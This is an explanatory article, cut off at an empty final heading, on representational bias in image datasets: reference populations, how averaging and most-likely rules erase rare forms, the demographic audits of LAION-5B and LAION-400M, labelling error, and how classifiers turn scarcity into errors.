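# Representational bias in image datasets: how vision models come to average out minorities and default to the majority

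## What representational bias is, and three ways a model can average

Representational bias is a mismatch between how often a group appears in a collection of images, or in the images a model produces, and how often it appears in a population chosen for comparison. The group may consist of people, objects or places. Computer vision systems, which recognise faces, sort photographs or draw pictures on request, learn most of their behaviour from such collections. They tend to make more mistakes on things that are rare in the collection. When a request leaves a detail open, they tend to fill it in with the most common option.

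A training set is the collection of examples engineers use to fit a model. Each example usually has a label, which may be a single word such as "happy" that an annotator picked from a list, or a caption that someone wrote for a picture on the web. During training, a program feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error. A classifier takes an image and returns a label. A generator produces a new image from a label or a written prompt. Many models also convert an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Face search works by comparing embeddings.

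Captions are incomplete labels because people rarely write down what they take for granted. In *Exploring the Datasets*, a lecture on image generators, Salvaggio gives the example that guests talk about a "gay wedding" but almost never a "straight wedding". Pictures of same-sex couples may therefore be labelled "gay wedding", while those labelled only "wedding" show everyone else.

### Three kinds of skew

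*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) divides the skew in facial-expression datasets into two kinds. Representational bias concerns the overall makeup of a dataset, including how many groups appear, how even their shares are and how far the largest group dominates. These datasets, for example, contain a great many people in their twenties. Stereotypical bias is a link between a group and some other attribute. In several of the same datasets, women are common among the faces labelled happy and men among those labelled angry.

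Either kind can occur without the other. For example, a dataset of 500 women and 500 men is balanced by gender. But if 400 of the women and 100 of the men are labeled "happy" and everyone else is labeled "angry", a classifier could get 80% of the labels right from gender alone, without using facial expressions. Balancing the number of women and men wouldn't help, because the numbers are already equal.

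A third kind, intersectional bias, is visible only when you look at two attributes together. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) found it in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. Women are over-represented among the younger faces and men among the older ones. Separate counts of gender and age can miss this, because a collection could be half female and half over forty and still contain no woman over forty.

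### Under-represented compared with what?

The term "under-represented" is meaningful only relative to a stated reference population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that "representative" is ambiguous in the same way. It can describe a subset that matches its parent dataset or a dataset that matches some population outside it.

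Whether a group counts as under-represented depends on the benchmark. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 pictures of doctors, and one ethnic group appears in 10% of them. If the group makes up 6% of residents in the country where the company sells the product, it is over-represented. If it makes up 18% of the world's people, it is under-represented by that measure. If the audit uses six ethnic categories and expects equal shares, the benchmark is about 17%, and the group is again under-represented. And if 10% of the doctors in the training set belonged to the group, the model has reproduced the group's share exactly. Each comparison is valid for a different purpose. The national figure suits a product for one country, the world figure suits a product for everyone, and equal shares suit someone who wants each group to be equally visible. Only the comparison with the training set can show whether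 the model added any skew of its own.

Equal shares depend on the choice of categories, so they are not a neutral standard. The LAION audit judged each race's share against a "balanced 16% baseline", roughly one in six. One of its two face-analysis tools started with seven categories, and the researchers merged East Asian and Southeast Asian so that the tools would agree. Equal shares would have given those two groups 29% of the faces between them before the merger, but only 17% afterwards. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, raise the same problem about South and East Asians, and doubt that any list of groups is the correct one.

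Dataset builders also choose between matching a population and covering it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trace several meanings of "representative sample" to surveys of the term from 1979, and two of them conflict. A miniature keeps every group at its true proportion. Coverage, which they nickname Noah's Ark, requires enough of every group regardless of proportion. A miniature of 1,000 people contains ten members of a group that forms 1% of the population, perhaps five of them women, which is far too few to measure an error rate.

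*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hate-speech detector for Portuguese. A random sample of online posts would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, with little from Angola or Mozambique. Usage also differs between countries. For example, one word for a queue in Portugal is a slur in Brazil. The amount of text a fair test needs from each community is not proportional to the community's size, and the same is true of face images. A miniature of the population is right for estimating a proportion, but coverage of every group is usually better for testing a model.

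### Two kinds of harm

A skewed dataset can hurt people in two ways. First, a system can work less well for some groups, which Bergman and colleagues call a capability harm. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues mention automatic pain recognition, where a system that works less well on infants from minority groups could leave their pain untreated. Second, the pictures themselves can leave a group out or show it only in demeaning or stereotyped roles.

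The two harms need different evidence. To find worse service, a tester compares error rates between groups, which doesn't require a population figure. To find absence, an auditor counts who appears in the output and must then defend a reference population. A face-matching system can fail a group badly even though it generates no images, while a generator might draw a group well whenever the prompt names it but omit the group from every other image. The vocabulary is not settled. Bergman and colleagues use "representational biases" for systems that demean a group or fail to recognise that it exists, which is closer to the second harm than to a count of shares.

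### Abstraction, and Galton's composites

When someone uses a trained model, it normally runs on its internal numbers, without access to the training set. These numbers amount to an abstraction, or summary, of each category, which the model applies to new cases. The summary depends on which examples were common. If a training set has many office chairs and few rocking chairs, the office chairs account for most of the adjustments during training, so the summary of "chair" fits them better. Salvaggio gives the example of a dataset of eight pictures, all of blonde women. If someone replaces one with a picture of a Black man, the model will still most likely return white women.

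Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who founded eugenics, made such a summary from photographs. In *Composite Portraits*, a talk from 1878, he described hanging eight portraits on the same pair of pins so that the eyes lined up. If a proper copy of one portrait needed eighty seconds of exposure, each of the eight got ten seconds on a single photographic plate. Lines that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, while individual peculiarities left little or no trace. "All that is common remains, all that is individual tends to disappear", Galton wrote in a later paper, which Art and Medicine's *Generic images* excerpts. Doubling a portrait's exposure doubled its weight in the composite, and the number of examples in a training set has much the same effect.

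In *Composite Portraiture*, Galton called the process "pictorial statistics" and argued that the general images in a person's mind form in a similar way. He used it for an ugly purpose, making composites of criminals, Jewish schoolboys and Royal Engineers. Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* describes how the results made social categories look like biological ones.

In 1878, Galton showed an audience composites of men convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery, and admitted that the composites were better looking than the individual men. Hyde Clarke, who was in the audience, objected that an average "did not represent a natural fact". Clarke said that averaging had eliminated the criminal characteristics, which the composites were meant to show, and left an ordinary man.

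### The mean, the most likely answer and the sample

"Averaging out" a minority can mean any of three operations, which affect the rare cases differently. Suppose a category has 100 examples, 80 of form 0 (say, a bare face) and 20 of form 1 (a face with glasses). A model must produce an answer for this category with no other information.

If the penalty is squared error, the expected penalty for answering *c* is 0.8*c*² + 0.2(1 − *c*)², which is smallest at *c* = 0.2. That is the mean, and it matches none of the 100 cases. As a picture, it would be a face with glasses at one-fifth strength, much like a Galton plate. If the penalty counts every miss equally, the best answer is 0, the most likely value. The model then produces a sharp, believable face, but never one with glasses. The third option is to draw at random in proportion to the data. Each answer is then a plausible face, and one in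 five has glasses, so the answers average 0.2 over the whole run even though each one is either 0 or 1.

| Rule | Answer | Share of rare form in output | Exact matches with a fresh case | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squared error | always 0.2 | none, only a blend | 0% | 0.16 |
| Most likely | always 0 | 0% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Sample in proportion | 0 or 1 at random | 20% | 68% | 0.32 |

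Sampling preserves the minority but is less accurate than the most-likely rule. In 100 new cases, it removes glasses from 16 people and adds them to 16 others on average, so its errors are equally common in both directions. Someone with glasses gets a matching picture only one time in five, but would never get one under the most-likely rule.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that asking for a "best" single forecast is meaningless until someone chooses an error measure, because each measure has its own best answer. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) lists the usual answers: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the mode, or most common value, when all misses count equally. In the 80/20 case the median is also 0, so switching from squared to absolute error removes even the faint trace of the rare form that the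 mean keeps.

Evidence about a particular case is often too weak to outweigh the majority's greater frequency. Jalal and colleagues consider a population of 80% dogs and 20% cats, and blurred photographs that are each at most twice as probable if the animal is a cat as if it is a dog. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that maximises accuracy therefore returns a dog for every photograph, including the most cat-like. Because dogs outnumber cats four to one, it would return a cat only if the photograph were more than four times as probable for a cat as for a dog.

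*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) has a neater example, in which the value that disappears lies between two others. A hidden value is −1, 0 or 1, and the observer sees it with random noise added. The mean can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, including on values that never occur. The most-likely rule returns only values that do occur, but if 0 makes up 20% of cases and the other two 40% each, the paper's formula implies that the rule never returns 0, whatever the observer sees. A fifth of the population is then missing from the results, although each individual answer looks reasonable.

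### Why a generator is not a composite

Salvaggio compares today's image generators to Galton's camera and describes them as "stacking" pictures within categories. The parallel with Galton's habit of sorting people by type is fair, but the comparison is wrong about the mechanism, because modern generators do not average stored photographs.

Most well-known image generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to a picture and have the network estimate the clean original, usually with squared error as the penalty. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the network's estimate each time. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal estimate at any step as a weighted mean of the training pictures, in which the pictures nearest to the current noisy image have the most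 weight. Under heavy noise, all the pictures have about the same weight, so in the 80/20 example the first estimate is near 0.2. As the noise is removed, one form gains weight and the other loses it, until the process settles on 0 or 1. From many random starts, an ideal sampler would settle on the rare form 20% of the time.

A network that fitted this formula perfectly would copy single training pictures instead of blending them. Dodson and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 1,000 small photographs and another on 50,000. They counted an output as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training picture than to the next nearest. By that test, 92.2% of the first model's outputs were copies, and none of the second's were. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) write in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that, with enough data, trained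 models often produce new samples that share the statistics of the data.

Researchers disagree about whether generated faces nevertheless look more average than real ones. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the generated ones. A generator that samples faithfully would keep a minority at its share of the training set, which may be far from its share of any country's population or the world's.

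## Counting who appears in a training set

Checking whether a model has kept a minority at its share of the training set requires counting who is in that set. Web-scale collections come with no record of who is in the pictures, and they are too large to label by hand. Auditors therefore choose the groups and a reference population, draw a sample of images, find the people in them, label each person, estimate how often the labels are wrong, and calculate shares and associations. A mistake at any step can move the result by several percentage points.

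Most of the evidence below comes from two large audits. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues counted the faces in a sample of LAION-5B. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled nearly every visible person in LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million captioned images (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026).

### Choosing groups and drawing a sample

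An audit can count only the groups on its list. Many auditors label faces with the model from *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), which was trained on 108,501 face photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the race categories of the US census, split Asians into several groups and added Middle Easterners. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them. An audit that uses this model will therefore count no Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, even in a dataset that contains them.

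Some auditors sort faces by skin type instead. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists base largely on how skin reacts to the sun. They compared gender with an even split, but age and skin type with each group's share of the world population, since an even split between toddlers and adults would make little sense. Estimates of the world share for the darkest of the six skin types range from 10% to 15%, so a dataset with 12% could be above or below the benchmark. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that skin colour changes with the lighting and cannot distinguish many groups, such as East Asian and White people.

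LAION publishes links to images, not the images themselves, and many of the links have stopped working. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled 1,004,277 links, about half from the English part of LAION-5B and half from the multilingual part. They retrieved 464,161 images, or 46%, and found 79,902 faces large enough to label. With that many faces, random sampling error is small. The English part alone had 37,331 faces, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 37,331), or about half a percentage point.

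That margin doesn't account for the dead links. Suppose White people make up 55% of the faces in the surviving images but only 45% in the lost ones. If both sets have equally many faces per image, the original share was 0.46 × 55% + 0.54 × 45%, or just under 50%. The dead links would have shifted the result by about five points, ten times the margin of error.

The download date can also affect the counts. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 after researchers found harmful content in it, and the audit used the cleaned version from 2024. A model trained on the original version learned from somewhat different images. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy of LAION-400M that they had collected in September 2022, when about 91% of the image–caption pairs were still available.

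### Finding people and labelling them

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a face detector and discarded faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels. Girrbach and colleagues detected whole bodies, so they could also count people facing away from the camera. To choose a minimum size, they shrank 1,286 pictures of people whose gender human annotators had labelled. At 30 pixels on the shorter side, an automatic labeller's output still matched the annotators' labels about 90% of the time, so they discarded any detection smaller than that. This removed more than a quarter of them and left 199,931,986 boxes, each around one detected person.

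Both cut-offs remove people in backgrounds and crowds. If a dataset shows one group mostly in portraits and another mostly in street scenes, the count will overstate the first group's share. A detector could also miss some groups more often than others. Girrbach and colleagues tested their detector on two sets of photographs with human labels. It found men and White people more often in one set, and did better on women and people with darker skin in the other. The differences were small and went in opposite directions, so detection probably did little to skew the count.

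Race, gender and age are hard to label from a photograph. For *FairFace*, three crowd workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted any answer that at least two of them gave. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the photograph, and if they also disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it. The labels therefore record how a person looks to strangers, and the faces that strangers find hardest to classify are missing from both the training images and the images used to measure accuracy.

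Girrbach and colleagues trained their own race classifier. They searched captions for country names and ethnic terms, took a million boxes per group and had three vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures) label each one. They kept a picture only if all three labels matched each other and the caption. Of the candidates for "Black", 33.5% passed this test, compared with only 2.7% of those for "Latino". They trained the classifier on 25,000 of the kept pictures per group, plus 25,000 that the models had all labeled "unclear".

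If any of the three models classified a Latino person as another group, that person was left out of the training data. The classifier therefore learned from the most typical-looking members of each group, so its own training data had the same loss of unusual cases that auditors are trying to measure with it.

None of these labels is self-reported. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023), an earlier paper by the LAION-5B auditors, argues that apparent categories are the right ones for studying a system whose only input is a face, because it can discriminate only by apparent age, gender and race. The argument is sound for studying unequal treatment, but not for counting the Latino people in a dataset. Kärkkäinen and Joo assumed that people can judge from a face whether someone is Latino. On photographs from outside their collection, their model recognised only 24.7% of the people whom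 annotators had labelled Latino. Both LAION audits also sort people only into men and women, which Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge contributes to the erasure of non-binary people.

### How labelling errors distort a count

Suppose a labeller recognises 94% of White faces and calls 20% of all other faces White. In a dataset that is half White, it will label 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 20%, or 57%, of the faces White. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias. If both rates are known, reversing the calculation gives the true share, (57 − 20) / (94 − 20) = 50%.

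A count can also be nearly right when many of the individual labels are wrong. If a group forms 5% of a dataset, and a labeller recognises 60% of its members but also gives the label to 3% of everyone else, the reported share is 3% + 2.85%, or 5.85%, which is close to the true share. But almost half of the people with the label don't belong to the group, so any association calculated from the labels will in large part describe other people.

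FairFace's published accuracy is 93.7% for White faces, close to the 94% in the first example, and 75.4% for everyone else. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite both numbers in support of their audit. The 75.4% is too optimistic for that purpose because it comes from FairFace's own collection and from a test with only four categories: White, Black, Asian and Indian. On tweets, news pictures and protest photographs, Kärkkäinen and Joo measured 92.8% for White people and 63.9% for everyone else. For Southeast Asians, accuracy was 37.6%. Some of these errors are between two minorities and leave the White share unchanged, so the 20% above is only an illustration.

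The LAION-5B audit also used a second face-analysis tool, DeepFace, which appears to be less accurate. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested both tools on faces that image generators were prompted to produce. It left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces because labellers often confuse them with others. The table also includes Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' figures for FairFace's own collection and Kärkkäinen and Joo's results on outside photographs. The tests did not all use the same race categories.

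| Test images | FairFace, race | DeepFace, race | FairFace, gender | DeepFace, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces, four race categories | 95–96% | 88% | over 99% | 93% |
| FairFace's own collection | 94% for White people, 75% for others | 68% | 94% | no figure |
| Tweets, news and protest photographs | 82% | not tested | 96% | not tested |

The generated faces were the easiest to classify, perhaps because image generators tend to produce typical members of the group requested. Accuracy on these faces is a poor guide to accuracy on photographs from the web.

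Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tools learned from similar pictures. If all three of Girrbach and colleagues' vision-language models label light-skinned Latino people as White, comparing the models won't reveal the mistake. The classifier trained on their labels then learns it, and the test counts it as correct because the test labels come from the same three models. The classifier's 87% accuracy on race therefore measures its agreement with those models. For gender, Girrbach and colleagues did compare the classifier with human labels, and it matched 95% of them on one set of photographs and 90% on another. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that their two tools may share biases, and they call for a check against human labels or people's own descriptions of themselves.

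Lafargue and colleagues propose a statistical test that allows for labelling error. If a labeller is wrong 13% of the time, they replace a random 13% of its labels with values drawn from the reference population, repeat this many times and take the median result. In 135 tests on two face datasets, this raised the number of passes from 6 to 20. The method guards against declaring a bias because of noisy labels, but it can't remove errors that all go in the same direction. In the 57% example, where the labeller is wrong 13% of the time, replacing 13% of the labels with coin tosses lowers the reported share only to 56%, even though the dataset is perfectly even.

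Having people check a sample of the dataset itself works better, because the correction doesn't depend on how the tool performed on other photographs. An auditor could take 400 random faces that the tool labelled White and 400 that it labelled something else, and ask people to label them again. If the tool labelled 57% of the whole dataset White, and the reviewers label 82% of the first batch and 7% of the second White, the corrected share is 0.57 × 82% + 0.43 × 7%, or about 50%, with a margin of roughly two and a half points. This estimate still depends on the judgment of the people who label the 800 faces.

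### The shares in LAION-5B and LAION-400M

FairFace and DeepFace both labelled 50 to 60% of the faces in the LAION-5B sample White, and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented in both sets of labels. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of the faces male, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. FairFace also labelled more faces Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did, but with either tool, Black, Indian and Latino people made up less than an equal share. The multilingual part was only slightly more diverse by race than the English part, and it had a higher proportion of men.

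Girrbach and colleagues labelled about 42% of the boxes around people in LAION-400M as male and 35% as female. The rest were unclear or contained people of both genders. About 28% were labelled White, four times as many as were labelled Black, the next largest group. Race was unclear in more than half.

Most of the gap between the two figures for White people, 28% in LAION-400M and 50 to 60% in LAION-5B, comes from the unclear cases. FairFace and DeepFace assign a race to every face, whereas the LAION-400M classifier can label a face unclear. If 52% of the boxes are unclear, White people make up 28 / 48, or 58%, of the rest. If only half were unclear, the share would be 56%. Both results fall within the LAION-5B range.

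This calculation assumes that people whose race was marked unclear have the same racial mix as everyone else, which is probably not true. In tests, the LAION-400M classifier marked White people as unclear more often than people of other races, so the White share may be higher than 58%. The two audits also cover different collections, and one counts faces while the other counts bodies. Their agreement supports only the rough claim that White people make up a little over half of those with a recognisable race.

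Of the LAION-400M boxes labelled either male or female, 55% (42 / 77) are male. That is much closer to FairFace's estimate for LAION-5B than to DeepFace's, which was over 70%. FairFace also labelled gender more accurately when both tools were tested on the same generated faces. If a tool correctly labelled 97% of men but mislabelled 30% of women as men, it would label 69% of people as men in a dataset that was 58% male. Such errors may have inflated DeepFace's estimate.

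To compare many datasets, auditors often reduce the group shares to one number. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* recommends the effective number of species, a measure from ecology. This is the number of equally large groups that would be as diverse as the real mix, calculated as exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each group's share. For four groups at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is about 2.6. The more familiar imbalance ratio, the size of the largest group divided by that of the smallest, can mislead when a group is missing. JAFFE, a facial-expression dataset, contains only Japanese women, so its largest and smallest gender groups are the same group and the ratio is 1, which normally means perfect balance. The effective number is also 1, but this correctly indicates that only one gender is present. Both measures score equal shares as best, so neither is much use to someone who has chosen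 a different reference population.

### Measuring associations with Ducher's Z

Shares can't reveal a link between a group and something else, such as men and anger. For this, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use Ducher's Z, a measure that comes from biology. It compares how often two attributes occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, which is the product of their shares. It then divides the difference by the largest difference possible in that direction:

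- If the pair is rarer than expected, Z = (observed − expected) / (expected − smallest possible overlap).
- If the pair is more common than expected, Z = (observed − expected) / (largest possible overlap − expected).

The largest possible overlap is the smaller of the two shares. The smallest possible overlap is zero, unless the shares add up to more than 100%, when it is the amount above 100%. Z ranges from −1, when the pair is as rare as the shares allow, to 1, when it is as common as they allow.

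Suppose a group makes up 40% of a dataset and an expression appears on 10% of the faces. If the two were unrelated, 4% of faces would show a member of the group with that expression. The auditor finds 2%. Since the smallest possible overlap is zero, Z = (2 − 4) / (4 − 0), or −0.5. The group makes up 20% of the people with that expression, half its share of the dataset. If the auditor had found 7% instead, Z would be (7 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.5, since the largest possible overlap is 10%.

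In LAION-5B, with FairFace's labels, Z was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness. If men make up 59% of all faces, a Z of 0.42 means that about 76% of the angry faces are male. Z also works for two demographic attributes, and was 0.35 for women and ages 20 to 29 and −0.32 for women and Middle Eastern people. DeepFace and FairFace both found fewer Middle Eastern women than expected, but they disagreed about Black women. DeepFace found fewer than expected and FairFace found slightly more, a disagreement that an audit with only one tool would have missed.

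To test how stable the values were, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from their own data and recalculated Z for each. The value for men and anger was between 0.40 and 0.43 in 95% of them. Like the margin of error for shares, this range accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the labels, and the tool that labelled the expressions was only 66% accurate on its own test set.

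The audit excluded groups below 1% of the dataset because their Z values are unreliable. In a sample of 80,000 faces, for example, a group at 0.5% and an expression at 1% would be expected to coincide in only four faces, so one face more or less can change Z by 0.25. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves the audit without results for the smallest minorities. Measuring them would require a larger sample or a targeted search.

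### Crime words and other captions

Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" or "fraud", and compared the people in them with those in the whole dataset. The share of men in these images was 57% higher than expected. The share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, about three times the expected share, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

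These percentages are relative changes, so they aren't comparable with Z. A group at 3% can triple, but a group at 58% can grow by at most 72%, which would bring it to 100%. The captions also don't establish that the person in the picture committed a crime. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery", which could bring in police officers, lawyers and people holding phones. The result is still a problem for anyone training a model on these captions, because the model can learn to link a word with an appearance regardless of why the person was pictured.

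The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for images of Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share for any racial group. The share was 33% for images of men and 21% for images of women. Although captions for images of women were less often negative by this measure, they scored higher than those for men on a test for hate speech, and many of the highest scores came from pornographic material.

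Girrbach and colleagues also generated a description of each person and looked for topics that were unusually common for each combination of race and gender. The topics for White people were general ones such as ageing, pregnancy and management, while those for other groups were more often tied to a region or religion, including Islam, Bollywood and sepak takraw, a Southeast Asian ball game. They take this as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. But part of the pattern may come from their method, because they used country names and ethnic terms to find training pictures for the race classifier. The crime words and the negative captions are better evidence of a skew in the data itself.

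These counts also account for much of the gender bias in models trained on LAION data. Rebalancing a dataset requires them as well as the overall shares.

### Countries, objects and the older audits of ImageNet

Audits of this kind began with much smaller collections. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs from 2009, was for years the standard training set for classifiers. In 2019, Dulhanty and Wong estimated the age and gender of the faces in two parts of it, and Girrbach and colleagues summarise the results. In the images for a well-known 2012 competition, 41.6% of the faces appeared female and 1.7% appeared to be over 60. Men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.1%. In the "person" categories, which sort pictures of people by type and which other researchers have criticised, 31.1% appeared female. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite another audit, which traced 45% of ImageNet's images to the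 United States.

The web collections that replaced ImageNet are far larger but still uneven. Girrbach and colleagues counted the captions in LAION-400M that mention a country or its adjective, and found about 1.71 million for France and 1.59 million for India. India has about twenty times as many people, so France gets roughly twenty times as many mentions per inhabitant. China is mentioned most often, but fewer than a quarter of the images with those captions show a recognisable person. Among images with people, the United States comes first and China fourth.

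Counting the captions that mention a country or nationality is an unreliable way to estimate how many pictures were taken in each place. A caption containing "French" may describe a French bulldog or a French window. People also tend to leave out what they take for granted, so they seldom name the country when they caption a picture of their own street, just as wedding guests don't write "straight wedding". The count is therefore more likely to miss pictures people take in their own country than pictures taken by tourists.

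Counting objects takes the same six steps, with a list of objects in place of the list of groups. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Udandarao and colleagues did this in 2024 for 4,029 concepts in several datasets, including LAION-400M. They searched the captions for each concept, ran a program that tags the objects visible in a picture, and counted the images in which both methods found the concept. Many captions did not match their pictures, so a count from captions alone would have been wrong. Ducher's Z also works for objects, so an auditor could use it to measure how closely a dataset associates weddings with white dresses.

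Rare kinds of objects are as easy to undercount as rare kinds of people. The owner of a rocking chair may caption a photograph of it "my new chair", and a tagging program that has seen few rocking chairs may also label it "chair". The picture is then counted only as a chair, so the dataset appears to have fewer rocking chairs than it does. To estimate how many are missing from the count, someone has to look through a random sample of the pictures tagged "chair".

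## How a classifier turns scarcity into errors

If rocking chairs make up 2% of a training set, they also have 2% of the weight in the average used to measure a classifier's error during training. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, write the usual objective as the average penalty over all training examples plus weight decay, a term that discourages large parameter values. The penalty is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A confident wrong answer gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one, but every image counts once in the average, whichever group it comes from.

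Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98% of images from a group that makes up 95% of the data, and 60% of the remaining images. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%. A developer who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that the classifier mislabels two in five images from the smaller group.

Cutting the large group's error rate from 2% to zero would raise overall accuracy by 1.9 points. Raising the small group's accuracy from 60% to 98% would raise overall accuracy by the same amount. If the classifier can make only one of these improvements, overall accuracy provides no basis for preferring the one that helps the small group, even though that group would gain 19 times as many points as the large group would.

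The small group's low weight matters most when the model lacks the capacity to fit both groups well. A network with enough capacity can fit every training example from both, but it may still do worse on new pictures of the small group, because a few examples rarely cover all the ways the group's members can look.

### Prior odds

An accurate classifier may pick the common category even when a picture looks more like the rare one. Suppose a training set has 95 pictures of one category for every 5 of another, and a new picture's features are ten times as likely in the rare category as in the common one. The odds in favour of the rare category are 10 × 5/95, or about 0.53 to 1, so the classifier picks the common one. It would pick the rare category only if the features were more than 19 times as likely there.

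The two categories' shares in the training set may differ from their shares where someone uses the classifier. If the categories are equally common there, ten out of every eleven such pictures show the category that was rare in training, and the classifier gets all ten wrong.

Scarcity causes few errors on clear pictures. If the evidence in the image favours the rare category by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still about 53 to 1 in its favour after accounting for its rarity. The errors therefore occur mostly with small, dark or partly hidden objects, and a test that uses only clear photographs will miss them.

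Prior odds also affect only the choice between labels. They can explain why a classifier labels a rare bird as a common species, but not why it fails to recognise a rocking chair as a chair, since rocking chairs and office chairs have the same label.

### Category means that miss their own members

A simple classifier might measure one feature of each picture and pick the category with the nearest mean. If 95% of the pictures in category A have a value of 0 and 5% have a value of 10, the mean of A is 0.5. If category B has a mean of 7, a rare member of A with a value of 10 is 9.5 from A's mean but only 3 from B's, so the classifier calls it B.

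Collecting more examples of the rare form wouldn't solve this. With equal numbers of both forms, A's mean would be 5, and a picture at 10 would still be closer to B. If the form at 10 made up more than 70% of A, the classifier would label it correctly, but the pictures at 0 would then be closer to B. No mix of the two forms works for both, because one mean can't represent two separate clusters. A classifier that stored a mean for each form would label both correctly.

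Deep networks, the many-layered models behind most image classifiers, can avoid the problem because they learn the features too. A network converts each picture into an embedding, whose numbers are called features, and its last layer compares them with a list of numbers for each category. Fang and colleagues describe neural collapse, an effect discovered earlier by Papyan, Han and Donoho. Late in training on balanced data, the features of every training picture converge on its category's mean, and the network in effect picks the nearest mean. In the example, training moves the pictures at 10 to where the other members of A are.

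Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, cite experiments on three standard datasets in which the features of new test pictures did not collapse. The features of a rocking chair that looks unlike any in the training set could therefore still end up closer to those of another category.

Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, measured how much worse a different kind of classifier performs when a subject looks unusual. They labeled photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, by adding noise to each photograph, having the generator estimate that noise once for each possible label, and choosing the label that gave the smallest error. Because this method gives every label the same prior odds, those odds don't affect the choice.

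Kim and colleagues selected 1,000 typical and 1,000 atypical images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, based on how close each image was to its neighbours. Accuracy was 79.18% on the typical images and 73.07% on the atypical ones. After further training that rewarded the generator for producing unusual images, both figures rose and the gap shrank from six points to about two. This suggests the gap was partly due to how well the generator had learned unusual appearances. But the original model scored 85.38% on CIFAR-10 as a whole, higher than on either group, so something besides typicality must have differed between the tests.

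### Shortcuts

A classifier can also fail on a rare case because it relies on something that usually accompanies the category. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land.

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each have the matching background. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, but it always misclassifies a duck in a forest. A classifier that uses only the bird, and is right 90% of the time on any background, is less accurate on average. Training that minimises average error therefore favours the classifier that uses the background.

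A classifier that uses both clues can still mislabel the duck. The forest favours "land bird" by 19 to 1, and the duck's shape favours "waterbird" by 9 to 1. If the clues are independent, "land bird" wins by about 2 to 1. The background acts like a prior that changes from picture to picture, and the classifier overrides it only when the bird is unusually clear.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour. Few of the people labelled blond are men, so a classifier trained on these photographs to detect blond hair can use signs that someone is a woman as evidence that the person is blond.

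*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), which studies CelebA because of this kind of correlation, describes two patterns of error. Representational bias can lead to more errors overall for groups that are rare in the whole dataset. Stereotypical bias can lead to errors that mostly go in one direction for groups that are rare within one label. For example, a blond man is more likely than a blond woman to be mislabeled "not blond".

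How much a model relies on shortcuts also depends on what it has to learn. Kim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers made from diffusion models relied on shortcuts less. A likely reason is that a diffusion model has to learn the whole image, while an ordinary classifier needs only the features that separate the labels.

### Minority collapse

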